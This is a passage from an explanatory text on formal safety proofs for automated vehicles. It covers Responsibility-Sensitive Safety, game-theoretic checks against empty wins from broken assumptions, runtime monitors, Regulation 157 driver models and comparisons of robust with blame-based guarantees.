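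Ordinary RSS also does nothing to get a car to its destination, so goal-aware RSS adds a goal to the rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a car that must cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a given place. The goal-aware rule guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, but only if the other cars keep a constant speed.

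Real cars change speed, so Eberhart and colleagues combine two rules. The car follows the goal-aware rule while the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car abandons the stopping place and falls back on the ordinary RSS rule, which still prevents collisions under its own weaker assumptions. Eberhart and colleagues prove both guarantees, and in their experiments the car stayed safe and reached the goal when that was possible.

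*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this version, a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The conclusions do not depend on the equations of motion, so engineers can check what the duties imply before they choose braking limits.

### Avoiding blame is not avoiding harm

A controller designed to be blameless might drive into a situation that it can predict will end badly, as long as someone else will be at fault. The passively safe robot that stops in front of the cart does this. Commercial interests are another concern. Hasuo notes that unclear responsibility exposes the makers of automated cars to unpredictable liability, and that RSS could help by defining responsibility clearly. The researchers who first proposed RSS worked for Mobileye, which develops such cars and so has an interest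 in how responsibility is defined.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that RSS requires a driver to be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes, rather than insist on her rights. If someone runs a red light and she can brake in time without causing another accident, the fifth rule requires her to brake, and she shares the responsibility if she doesn't. The same reasoning explains the evasive braking in the cut-in example.

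This answers the objection once a danger is visible, but it is less help with the choices made before then. In another of their examples, a car with a green light approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

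Suppose Angel approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. She reacts after half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). With the acceleration limit used before, RSS puts the safe distance at 26 metres. The pedestrian stepped out closer than that, so Angel is blameless under RSS. If she had approached at 10 m/s, she would have stopped after about 13 metres. An engineer who finds the collision unacceptable can add a duty to slow to 10 m/s whenever someone is waiting at the kerb. Angel can do this whatever Demon does, and here it would have prevented the collision.

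## Checking that the proof does not profit from broken assumptions

Many of the repairs so far lead to a theorem of the form "if the assumption holds, then Angel is safe". Angel can make this statement true by staying safe, but also by making the assumption fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player a few minutes before the end.

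Their technical example is a system that must answer every request with a grant in the next step. The assumptions are that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request its users can only ask again too early or stop asking, and either one breaks an assumption.

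Bloem and colleagues argue that a good system should have four aims:

- be correct: keep the guarantee whenever the assumption holds;
- don't be lazy: keep the guarantee as well as possible even when the assumption fails;
- never give up: if no strategy can enforce the guarantee, try anyway, because the other side may not do its worst;
- cooperate: let the other side keep the assumption, or help it to.

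An "if … then" theorem guarantees only the first goal. None of the eleven approaches they compared in 2014 fully achieved all four.

### A cut-in that wins on paper

Hybrid games have the same flaw because a player who has to move but has no permitted move loses at once. Suppose Angel wants to move in front of Demon on a motorway. She drives at a constant speed and he is 10 m/s faster. She chooses the gap g at which she moves in, and he then chooses how hard to brake, up to 8 m/s². An engineer adds the traffic rule that drivers must brake hard enough not to hit the car ahead:

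```
1   g := *;  ?(0 < g ≤ 20);
2   b := ⊗;  !(0 ≤ b ≤ 8 ∧ 2·b·g > u²);
3   {g' = −u, u' = −b  &  u ≥ 0}^d
```

Here u is Demon's speed relative to Angel's. Slowing down to her speed uses up u²/(2b) metres of the gap, so he avoids her exactly if 2·b·g > u². The safety claim is

`u = 10 → ⟨line 1; line 2; line 3⟩ g > 0`

Working backwards shows which gaps are safe for Angel to choose:

1. Before line 3, she wins if 2·b·g > u².
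2. Before line 2, she wins if every b that passes the opponent test satisfies 2·b·g > u². The test already contains this condition, so she always wins.
3. In line 1, she can therefore choose any gap she likes.

At a gap of 5 metres, Demon would have to brake at more than 10 m/s². No value of b passes the test, so he loses and the proof succeeds. On a real road, he would brake at 8 m/s² and hit her at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). The most permissive control envelope would allow this cut-in.

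The engineer has assumed what the proof was supposed to show. Brenguier notes that the goal itself is always a sufficient assumption but a useless one, because it leaves nothing to do. The mistake is easy to make here because the assumption looks like an ordinary traffic rule.

Giving Demon his own goal does not rule out empty wins. In Butte and Platzer's semi-competitive logic, Angel wins whenever she wins the ordinary game, even if that win is empty.

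### The permitted-move check

To prevent empty wins, one has to check that **in every state Angel can bring about, Demon still has a permitted move.** In the cut-in game, this means

`∃b (0 ≤ b ≤ 8 ∧ 2·b·g > u²)`

which simplifies to 16·g > u². At a relative speed of 10 m/s, Angel has to leave more than 6.25 metres. Adding this condition to her own test in line 1 makes her responsible for it.

In larger games, one can find empty wins by replacing the safety goal with "false". Nobody can reach that goal, so Angel can win only if Demon gets stuck. By determinacy, the check therefore amounts to proving

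`[line 2; line 3] true`

which means that Demon can get through both lines without losing by the rules. The check also covers conditions after the & sign. As Platzer defines the game, Demon loses if he controls a motion whose condition is false at the start.

If Demon decides how often the game repeats, one has to check a single round, starting from every state that Angel's strategy allows. Checking the whole game at once would prove nothing, because Demon can always avoid getting stuck by playing no rounds.

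The check is necessary because Angel wins from any state where Demon is stuck, whatever her goal is. A real driver in that state will still do something, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The bounded-time models of ACAS X have this gap when no safe advisory is left, and the "safeable" models close it by requiring a safe follow-up.

Passing the check is not always enough. Suppose the engineer removes 2·b·g > u² from line 2 and adds g > 0 after the & in line 3, reasoning that two cars cannot overlap. From a gap of 5 metres, Demon now always has a permitted move, but only because he can make his motions shorter and shorter. He can never reach the moment of impact, so Angel wins again.

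The stronger check requires that time can go on. It asks for a condition K, true at the start, such that

`K → [round] (K ∧ t = ε)`

where t is the round's clock and ε its full length. From any state in K, Demon can then complete a full round, whatever Angel does, and be in K again. By induction, he can continue for any number of rounds.

This check reveals a mistake in line 2 if the original cut-in game continues for more rounds. Once Demon has slowed to Angel's speed, u is 0. The test still requires him to brake, but line 3 does not let him go slower than Angel, so no time can pass. The test should allow b = 0 when u = 0.

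Even a Demon who can always continue may have only moves that no real driver would make. At a gap of 6.3 metres, he has to brake at 7.9 m/s² immediately. If he needs half a second to respond, he travels 5 metres before he starts braking. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 12.5 metres, so Angel needs a gap of more than 17.5 metres to leave him room for both.

### Letting the opponent keep a fairness assumption

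With fairness assumptions, Angel can cheat without leaving Demon stuck. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a three-by-two-cell maze. Angel's robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and Demon's has to keep visiting the other two. Walls force both through the middle, so Angel needs the assumption that Demon will keep travelling between his corners and not block the passage forever.

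The synthesis tool slugs, which constructs a controller automatically from a specification, found a strategy for Angel. Her robot waits until Demon's robot has gone up, then drives into Demon's lower corner and stays there forever. Demon's robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and Angel wins without visiting her own corners again. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

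One remedy is to accept only assumptions that Demon can fulfil whatever Angel does. Chatterjee and colleagues require this of the assumptions they compute, and Brenguier proves that these are exactly the assumptions that Angel has no strategy to break. In the maze, this requirement would rule out the assumption, because Angel can occupy Demon's corner.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict Angel's strategy instead. After every finite play in which Angel follows her strategy, Demon must still have some way to fulfil the assumption. In the strategy their algorithm finds, Angel's robot waits for Demon's robot to reach its upper corner before going up to its own. The computing time still grows with the square of the game's size, as in ordinary synthesis of this kind.

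They also show that one cannot add this requirement to Angel's goal. Whether a play meets the goal depends only on that play, while the requirement concerns what Demon could have done in other plays. The permitted-move check also needs a proof separate from the safety proof.

### Who breaks a rule first

Another remedy is to consider the order of violations. In GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, Angel must meet her step-by-step requirements for at least as long as Demon meets his. The system that never grants a request now loses, because its users have done nothing wrong when it fails to grant the first request.

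Bloem and colleagues point out that if a grant is due only eventually, the system never breaks its duty by waiting, so it can again refuse every request until its users break the assumption. Angel's duties therefore need deadlines.

On the motorway, Angel's duty could be to leave more than 17.5 metres when she moves in. If she leaves only 5, she breaks it in line 1, before Demon has to pass his test in line 2. If the engineer writes this duty as a test on her in line 1, she loses immediately. The engineer could instead use a variable to record her violation, as in the blame-based goal of the previous section, but then Demon's duty must also become a recorded violation. If it remained an opponent test, he would fail it and end the game in her favour before her goal was evaluated.

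### Tolerating violations and making the best of a lost state

The first two remedies keep Angel from provoking violations, but Demon may still break a rule on his own. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the "if … then" specification allows the system to stop serving all of them, even when it could just make one plane wait.

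One way to require more is k-resilience. A k-resilient system keeps its guarantee despite up to k violations of step-by-step assumptions, as long as it then has enough time without violations to recover. A following car can get this resilience from extra distance. In the earlier example, a leader who braked at 9 m/s² instead of 8 for a tenth of a second reduced the follower's safety margin by 37 centimetres. An extra metre covers two such lapses but not always a third, and the follower has to drop back before she can tolerate more.

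Other violations put Angel in a state from which Demon can win. A proof of her winning strategy does not cover that state, but some moves are still better than others. Suppose Angel drives behind Demon, both at 30 m/s, and she can brake at up to 6 m/s² and he at up to 8. She needs a gap of almost 19 metres to be sure of avoiding a collision, but has only 15. If she starts braking when he does, she avoids a collision as long as he brakes at less than 7.5 m/s². If she does not brake, she will hit him when he stops.

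Bloem and colleagues describe a general method by Marco Faella for finding such strategies. Angel plays a winning strategy wherever she has one, and elsewhere she plays a strategy that would win if Demon cooperated. For parity goals, the resulting strategy is undominated and efficient to compute.

In *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2019) measure best effort by the share of the opponent's possible input sequences of a given size on which the controller succeeds. Their algorithm looks for a controller that reaches at least a chosen share, such as 95%. A hostile Demon can choose his inputs from the other 5%, so this share is not a probability of safety against him.

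### Monitoring the assumptions

None of these remedies shows whether the driver in front is keeping the assumption right now. For this, the car needs a monitor, a program that compares measurements with the verified model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method for deriving monitors with a proof that they are correct:

1. Take the model α from the safety proof. Let x stand for the measured values at one moment and x⁺ for those at the next.
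2. Write the question of whether the model can get from the first measurement to the second as `⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)`. This uses the logic without players, where ⟨α⟩ means "after at least one run".
3. Before the car is on the road, have a theorem prover turn this formula into plain arithmetic, without loops or differential equations.
4. While driving, insert the measured numbers. If the result is true, the safety proof applies to what has just happened.

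One can use this for a game by first restricting Angel to a proved control envelope. Every remaining run is then safe, so it no longer matters which player makes which choice.

In the car game, the part of the monitor that checks the leader's speed is

`w − D·t ≤ w⁺ ≤ w + C·t  ∧  w⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t ≤ T`

where w and w⁺ are his speeds at two measurements t seconds apart. If D is 8 m/s² and he slows from 30 to 29.1 m/s in a tenth of a second, the monitor raises an alarm, because the lowest permitted speed is 29.2 m/s.

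It would be simpler to monitor the safety condition x < y, but an alarm would then come only after the crash. Mitsch and Platzer explain that even the invariant, the condition that the proof maintains from round to round, is too late. Once it is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the car safe. They therefore use three monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
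| model monitor | whether the last two measurements fit the model | after the motion |
| controller monitor | whether the model permits the controller's command | before the command takes effect |
| prediction monitor | whether the command stays safe if the motion deviates from the model by a limited amount | before the command takes effect |

Monitors cannot replace the permitted-move check. A controller monitor derived from the original cut-in game would allow a cut-in at 5 metres, because line 1 permits it. The model monitor would raise an alarm only once Demon was braking too gently, by which time it would be too late to undo the cut-in.

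The KeYmaera X proof of the lengthwise RSS rules comes with a monitor derived from its model. The monitor accepts a decision if the distance is safe and both cars keep to their acceleration limits, or if the distance is unsafe and both respond properly. In a simulation, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating when it should already have been braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. If cars in such a simulation collide without an earlier alarm, the model itself is wrong.

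These monitors assume exact real arithmetic, which computers can only approximate. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a tool called VeriPhy closes this gap by generating programs that are themselves proved correct.

### What a monitor can miss

Measurement errors can hide a violation. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider an intruder aircraft that is supposed to fly at a constant speed of 0.5, measured with an error of up to 0.1 either way. Two measurements of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only successive measurements has to accept any change that small. The intruder can therefore speed up a little at a time without causing an alarm. Their improved monitor tracks which speeds are consistent with all the measurements so far, so it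 detects the gradual change.

No monitor can detect a broken fairness assumption, because no finite play violates one. Dimitrova and colleagues describe the same problem for a program that gives two clients access to a shared resource. The program may withdraw access only from a client that has finished or will never finish, but it cannot tell a client that is stuck forever from a slow one.

They solve this by assuming that the clients' behaviour before it starts to repeat, plus one full repetition, lasts at most k steps. A client that has held on for k steps will then hold on for ever, so the program can withdraw its access. Similarly, the robot's monitor can report that the pedestrian has blocked the crossing for more than T seconds in total.

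### What to do after an alarm

If the controller monitor flags a command, the computer can discard it and use one that the model permits. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this preserves safety because the bad command has not yet affected the car's motion.

An alarm from the model monitor is more serious because the unexpected motion has already happened. The proof for this case requires the fallback to begin when the violation begins, but a real monitor detects the violation only at the next measurement. The car therefore needs a safety margin, which the prediction monitor preserves by intervening early. If the deviation has no known limit, an early fallback can reduce the danger but cannot guarantee safety.

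A following car may already have such a reserve. Suppose Angel relies on D = 8 m/s² and keeps the minimum gap of 39 metres from the earlier table, which allows her half a second to respond. The leader then brakes at 10 m/s². If her monitor detects this within a tenth of a second and she immediately brakes at 6 m/s², she needs a gap of only 34 metres, even if she was accelerating until then, so she stops with about 5 metres to spare. If she takes the full half second to respond, she needs 50 metres and hits the leader.

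After an alarm, Angel should therefore start her fail-safe manoeuvre at once, without waiting to see whether the violation continues. Her computer can then check whether the current gap satisfies a second theorem with a higher limit on the leader's braking. If it does, she has a guarantee again. Otherwise, she should continue with the best-effort strategy, and any duty of minimal evasive effort still applies.

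She may also be able to ask a human driver for help. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that computes Demon's winning strategy in advance and monitors whether the other side's behaviour matches it. The system calls the human only if the behaviour matches, and early enough for the human to act. This avoids unnecessary alarms when Demon could win in theory but the other side isn't following the winning strategy.

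Engineers should also count the model monitor's alarms, because Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent alarms as a sign that the model is inadequate. If leaders on real roads often exceed D, the engineers need a new limit and a new proof.

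## Choosing between a robust and a blame-based guarantee

A proof can pass all these checks and still give the wrong kind of guarantee for its purpose. Robust and blame-based guarantees differ most clearly in a common motorway situation. Angel drives at 30 m/s. Demon is in the next lane, 2 metres to her side, and may swerve towards her at any moment.

| Guarantee | Theorem | Demands on Angel | If Demon breaks the assumption |
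|---|---|---|---|
| robust | no collision, whatever his brakes and tyres allow | never drive alongside him; stay 50 m behind him although he is in another lane | no guarantee, but this happens only if the engineers have underestimated his car |
| traffic rule | no collision while he keeps to his lane | none on his account | no guarantee, and her fail-safe manoeuvre may end where he now is |
| shared goal | no collision if he also wants to avoid one and joint action still can | avoid states from which joint action fails | no guarantee, for example if he is looking at his phone |
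| blame-based | any collision is somebody else's fault | keep a safe sideways distance and respond properly to danger | the theorem still holds, and she must still brake for him |

The robust theorem applies only when Demon is ahead of Angel. A car approaching from behind in the next lane can draw level with Angel whatever she does, and then force a collision as in the example of the boxed-in car. No controller can therefore have a fully robust guarantee on a busy road with several lanes.

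The blame-based guarantee lets Angel drive beside Demon. With the sideways limits from the cut-in example, a gap of half a metre is enough while neither car drifts. But if Demon swerves at 4 m/s², he reaches her after one second. She needs half a second to respond, and braking at 6 m/s² for the remaining half second puts her only 75 centimetres behind where she would have been. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, because Demon caused it, but the people in Angel's car may still be hurt.

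### The price of caution

Larger gaps mean fewer cars on the road. Suppose every car is 5 metres long, drives at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the minimum gap. The number of cars that pass a given point in an hour is then

`3600 · 30 / (gap + 5)`

With the gaps calculated earlier for a response time of half a second, this gives:

| Leader's hardest braking | Gap | Vehicles per hour and lane |
|---|---|---|
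| no limit (stops instantly) | 95.3 m | 1,080 |
| 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | 1,950 |
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| 6 m/s² | 20.3 m | 4,260 |

Guarding against cars in the next lane reduces traffic flow even more. If every driver on a two-lane carriageway stays 50 metres behind the nearest car ahead in either lane, the two lanes carry only 1,950 vehicles an hour in total. If drivers may travel side by side and assume braking of at most 8 m/s², the total is 4,900.

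A robust guarantee is more practical within a single lane. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a careful human driver who follows two seconds behind the car ahead. At 30 m/s that is a gap of 60 metres, which allows about 1,660 vehicles an hour. With a response time of half a second, this gap is enough to avoid a collision even if the leader brakes at 12.7 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake. An automated car that follows at this distance can therefore assume hardly anything about how the leader behaves and still be safe.

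A faster response can also allow a stronger guarantee without a much larger gap. A car that responds in a quarter of a second needs a gap of 40 metres if the leader may brake at 10 m/s², almost the same as a car that takes half a second and assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². It therefore makes sense to look for delays in the controller before tightening the limits on Demon.

The opposite happens when a car sends its planning task to an outside server by radio, because the response takes longer. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) lets the car use the server freely only while its distance is safe for the longer response time. When the distance becomes too short for that but still leaves the car time to switch back to its own computer and respond, the car enters a "guarded"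 state and prepares the switch.

Caution also causes unnecessary braking. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes an RSS-based assistant that brakes when a human driver gets too close to the car ahead. Sudden hard braking could be dangerous, so the assistant intervenes earlier and more smoothly.

### Three models on the same cut-ins

In 2021 the United Nations adopted Regulation 157, the first global regulation for approving cars that drive without constant human supervision. It applies to automated lane keeping on motorways. Its standard lies between the robust and the blame-based guarantee: the car must avoid every collision that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided. In the notation used for blame, Angel's goal is

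`c = 0 ∨ r = 1`

where r is 1 if a reference driver in her place would also have crashed. Everything then depends on the reference driver.

Under the regulation's rule for cut-ins, if Angel is faster than the other car by u m/s, she must avoid a collision when the time to collision at current speeds is more than u/12 + 0.35 seconds. If she is 10 m/s faster, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

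The regulation also describes a computer model of a "competent and careful driver". This driver begins reacting once the other car has moved far enough from the middle of its lane, takes 0.75 seconds to react, and brakes hard only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

Mattas and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, developed an alternative called the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which an amendment later added to the regulation. The FSM brakes in proportion to the danger. It calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. One, P, is high if Angel could not stop comfortably should the other car brake hard. The other, C, is high if a collision is imminent on the current course. With the values that Mattas and colleagues chose, the braking in m/s² is

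```
3·P          if C = 0
3 + 3·C      if C > 0
```

If both cars travel at 30 m/s and Demon is moving into Angel's path, Angel starts to brake very gently at a gap of about 112 metres, and her braking reaches 3 m/s² at about 35 metres.

Mattas and colleagues tested these models and RSS on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 99 severe cut-ins, all of which the human drivers handled without crashing, and 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

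| Model | Collisions in 99 cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| simple rule in Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |

The two models that avoided every collision also braked unnecessarily most often. The FSM did so in 6.5% of the pairs, twenty times as often as RSS, but RSS braked much harder. In the cases where the regulation's original models crashed, the human drivers had seen the cut-in coming and slowed down early, never braking harder than 3 m/s².

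RSS also caused some collisions in simulations by Mattas and colleagues. If a much slower car just ahead drifts gradually towards Angel's lane, she can pass it before it reaches her lane. RSS makes her brake, so she is still beside the car when it crosses the line. Under RSS she is blameless, although she would have avoided the crash if she hadn't braked.

Near-crashes are a harder test than ordinary traffic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 cut-ins from the United States in which the driver had narrowly avoided a crash. If the driver had not reacted, 24 would have ended in a crash. The competent and careful driver model crashed in 3 and typically braked half a second later than the human. It responds only once the other car reaches a certain position, however fast that car is moving sideways.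 The FSM never crashed and typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, in one case for a car two lanes away. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, concludes that neither model behaves like the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent.

*Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025) used real crashes to compare the regulation's two driver models with an idealised car that reacts earlier and brakes harder than any real one. In frontal cut-ins, one model avoided 38.5% of the crashes, the other 81.8% and the idealised car all of them. In the other cut-ins, even the idealised car could not prevent every crash by braking. This agrees with the analysis of a Demon who is alongside. A better controller helps a great deal against a car that cuts in ahead, but no controller can prevent some sideways collisions.

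### Generating crashes and attributing them

Recorded traffic contains few determined attackers, so Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained one. Their system, CARS, which they presented in May 2026, works as follows:

1. Start with a recorded traffic scene and let the driving software under test control one car.
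2. At every step, pick the surrounding car that is most likely to become a threat.
3. Let a model trained by reinforcement learning steer that car towards a collision.
4. After a crash, replay the scene with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver in place of the software.

Xiao and colleagues attribute a crash to the software if the reference driver avoids it. The table shows the share of crashes attributed to the software.

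| Traffic | FSM | Competent and careful driver | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On city streets, an RSS driver would have avoided almost every crash, so fulfilling the RSS duties does much more than keep a car free of blame. This result is probably too favourable, because the attacker had learned to hit the software under test. An attacker trained against an RSS driver would presumably hit one more often.

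Whether the software is held responsible can also depend on the choice of reference driver. All three driver models avoided 73.8% of the city crashes, none avoided 2.2%, and only some avoided the remaining 24%. The models can only brake, which helps explain the weaker results on roundabouts. CARS also uses only one attacker at a time and no pedestrians.

Attribution in this sense differs from blame under RSS. If an attacker swerves recklessly into a car that could still have braked in time, Xiao and colleagues attribute the crash to the software, whereas RSS can hold both drivers responsible.

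### What crash records can and cannot settle

A high share of crashes caused by others is weak evidence that a robotaxi fleet is safe. Suppose one fleet has ten crashes per million kilometres, eight of them caused by others, and a second fleet has four, two of them caused by others. Others caused 80% of the first fleet's crashes and only 50% of the second's. Yet both fleets cause two crashes per million kilometres, and the second is much better at avoiding crashes when other people make mistakes. Needless hard braking can also raise the share, because a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi usually gets the blame.

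The rate of crashes is therefore more informative than the share, but serious crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a system has an accident with a small probability p per hour, the chance of seeing none in 1/p hours is at least e⁻², or about 13%. They propose a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours. Testing for that rate would take more than a billion hours of driving, and every change to the software would restart the count. Crash records can reveal an assumption that often fails, but they cannot replace a proof about rare events.

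### Does such a car deserve the name "provably safe"?

People who hope to prove AI systems safe sometimes cite RSS as an example of what is already possible. Others object to calling a car "provably safe" when its proof allows collisions.

Defenders of the name answer that no car can stop others from hitting it. If safety meant that no harm ever occurred near a system, a system would have to control everyone else to be safe. Roads become safer when each driver follows rules that limit foreseeable dangers, so a proof that a car follows them is valuable. A proof that a program has no memory errors is likewise useful, even though a fraudster can still talk a user out of a password.

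Critics reply that people care about whether anyone gets hurt, and that the proof describes a world far simpler than the real one. The road may be more slippery than the car estimated, or the car's software may misread the lane layout. These critics see applying the model to real roads as the hardest part of the problem. Readers can also easily mistake "the car will not cause accidents" for "the car will not have accidents", which nobody has proved.

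Both sides have welcomed a compromise, which is to speak of safety "modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how far the assumptions shrink. This name is more accurate than "provably safe", which leaves out the assumptions the proof relies on.

The two sides also disagree about whether a simple verified program can supervise an unverified AI driver. Sceptics expect the program either to forbid so much that the car cannot drive well or to permit actions that nobody can prove safe. Tests of SANDRA suggest that supervision can make the car drive only slightly worse, at least on a simulated highway.

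The law may require a car to do more than avoid being at fault. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) cite a 2021 German law that requires automated cars to have an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. A car that stopped trying to avoid a crash because someone else was at fault would probably not comply. Zhao and colleagues add that a car must not classify a collision as unavoidable too early, since it would then prepare for the impact when it could still escape.

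#### Pedestrians in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues devote a section of the original RSS paper to pedestrians, so the objection that RSS ignores them is wrong about that paper. Under their rules, pedestrians have priority on residential streets, and cars must drive cautiously around them. Where cars have priority, they must still brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance.

For a person standing in a residential street, the paper assumes a response time of half a second and at most 2 m/s² for speeding up and slowing down. The person could move 25 centimetres before responding and another 25 while stopping, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of 15 metres, but the same parameters give only about 5.

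The objection is stronger if it concerns the assumptions. The 50 centimetres are enough only if a person who starts to move stops again almost at once. A child who keeps running at the assumed acceleration covers a metre in the first second. Under RSS, the child can then be to blame, despite never having heard of the rule and being the one who gets hurt.

### Criteria for the choice

Five questions help to decide which guarantee to aim for. Here are the answers for a warehouse robot, an aircraft with ACAS X and a city car:

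| Question | Warehouse robot | Aircraft | City car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify the assumption? | the operator, who controls the whole floor | aviation authorities, from aircraft limits and flight data | nobody in advance; the car can only monitor it |
| How often does it fail? | rarely, if the trucks have speed limiters | whenever the other pilot manoeuvres harder than assumed | often, across a large fleet |
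| Does a failure leave a fallback? | yes, the robot can stop | sometimes, a stronger or reversed advisory | usually braking, but not against a sudden swerve |
| Do others have to follow the same rules? | yes, as a condition of working there | largely, through aviation rules | by law, but many break it and small children do not know it |
| Who bears the harm? | workers | everyone on board both aircraft | often pedestrians and cyclists |

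The warehouse operator can make the assumptions true. If a forklift truck travels at 3 m/s, as in the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to start braking about 10 metres from it to leave the truck room to stop. If the operator limits the trucks to 1 m/s, 3 metres is enough. The guarantee is still blame-based, because a driver could fail to brake. If the operator also fits the trucks with automatic brakes, stopping no longer depends on the driver, and the guarantee becomes robust as long as the brakes work.

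**For an aircraft**, a blame-based guarantee has little value. The aircraft cannot stop and wait, and a collision would kill people on both sides whoever was at fault. Robustness also requires only a fairly small change in how the aircraft flies. In the earlier example, allowing for an intruder who accelerates at g/8 meant starting to climb about two seconds sooner. The limit on the intruder's acceleration needs careful choice, though, because the strongest ACAS X theorem does not cover an intruder who accelerates at g/4, the rate assumed for ACAS X's own pilots. The simpler theorem, for advisories that stay safe for ever, can cover such an intruder if Angel can accelerate at g/2.

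A city car needs different guarantees for different encounters. For the car ahead, a robust guarantee adds little to the required gap at low speed. At 14 m/s, allowing for a leader who brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 lengthens the gap from about 14 metres to 16. For cars alongside and at junctions, no robust guarantee is available, so the best provable guarantee is a blame-based one with a duty of evasive braking.

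Near pedestrians, the car should do more than RSS requires, because they bear the harm while the car's owner benefits from the higher speed. Slowing from 14 to 10 m/s when someone is waiting at the kerb, as suggested earlier, adds only about a second and a half over the last 50 metres before a crossing.
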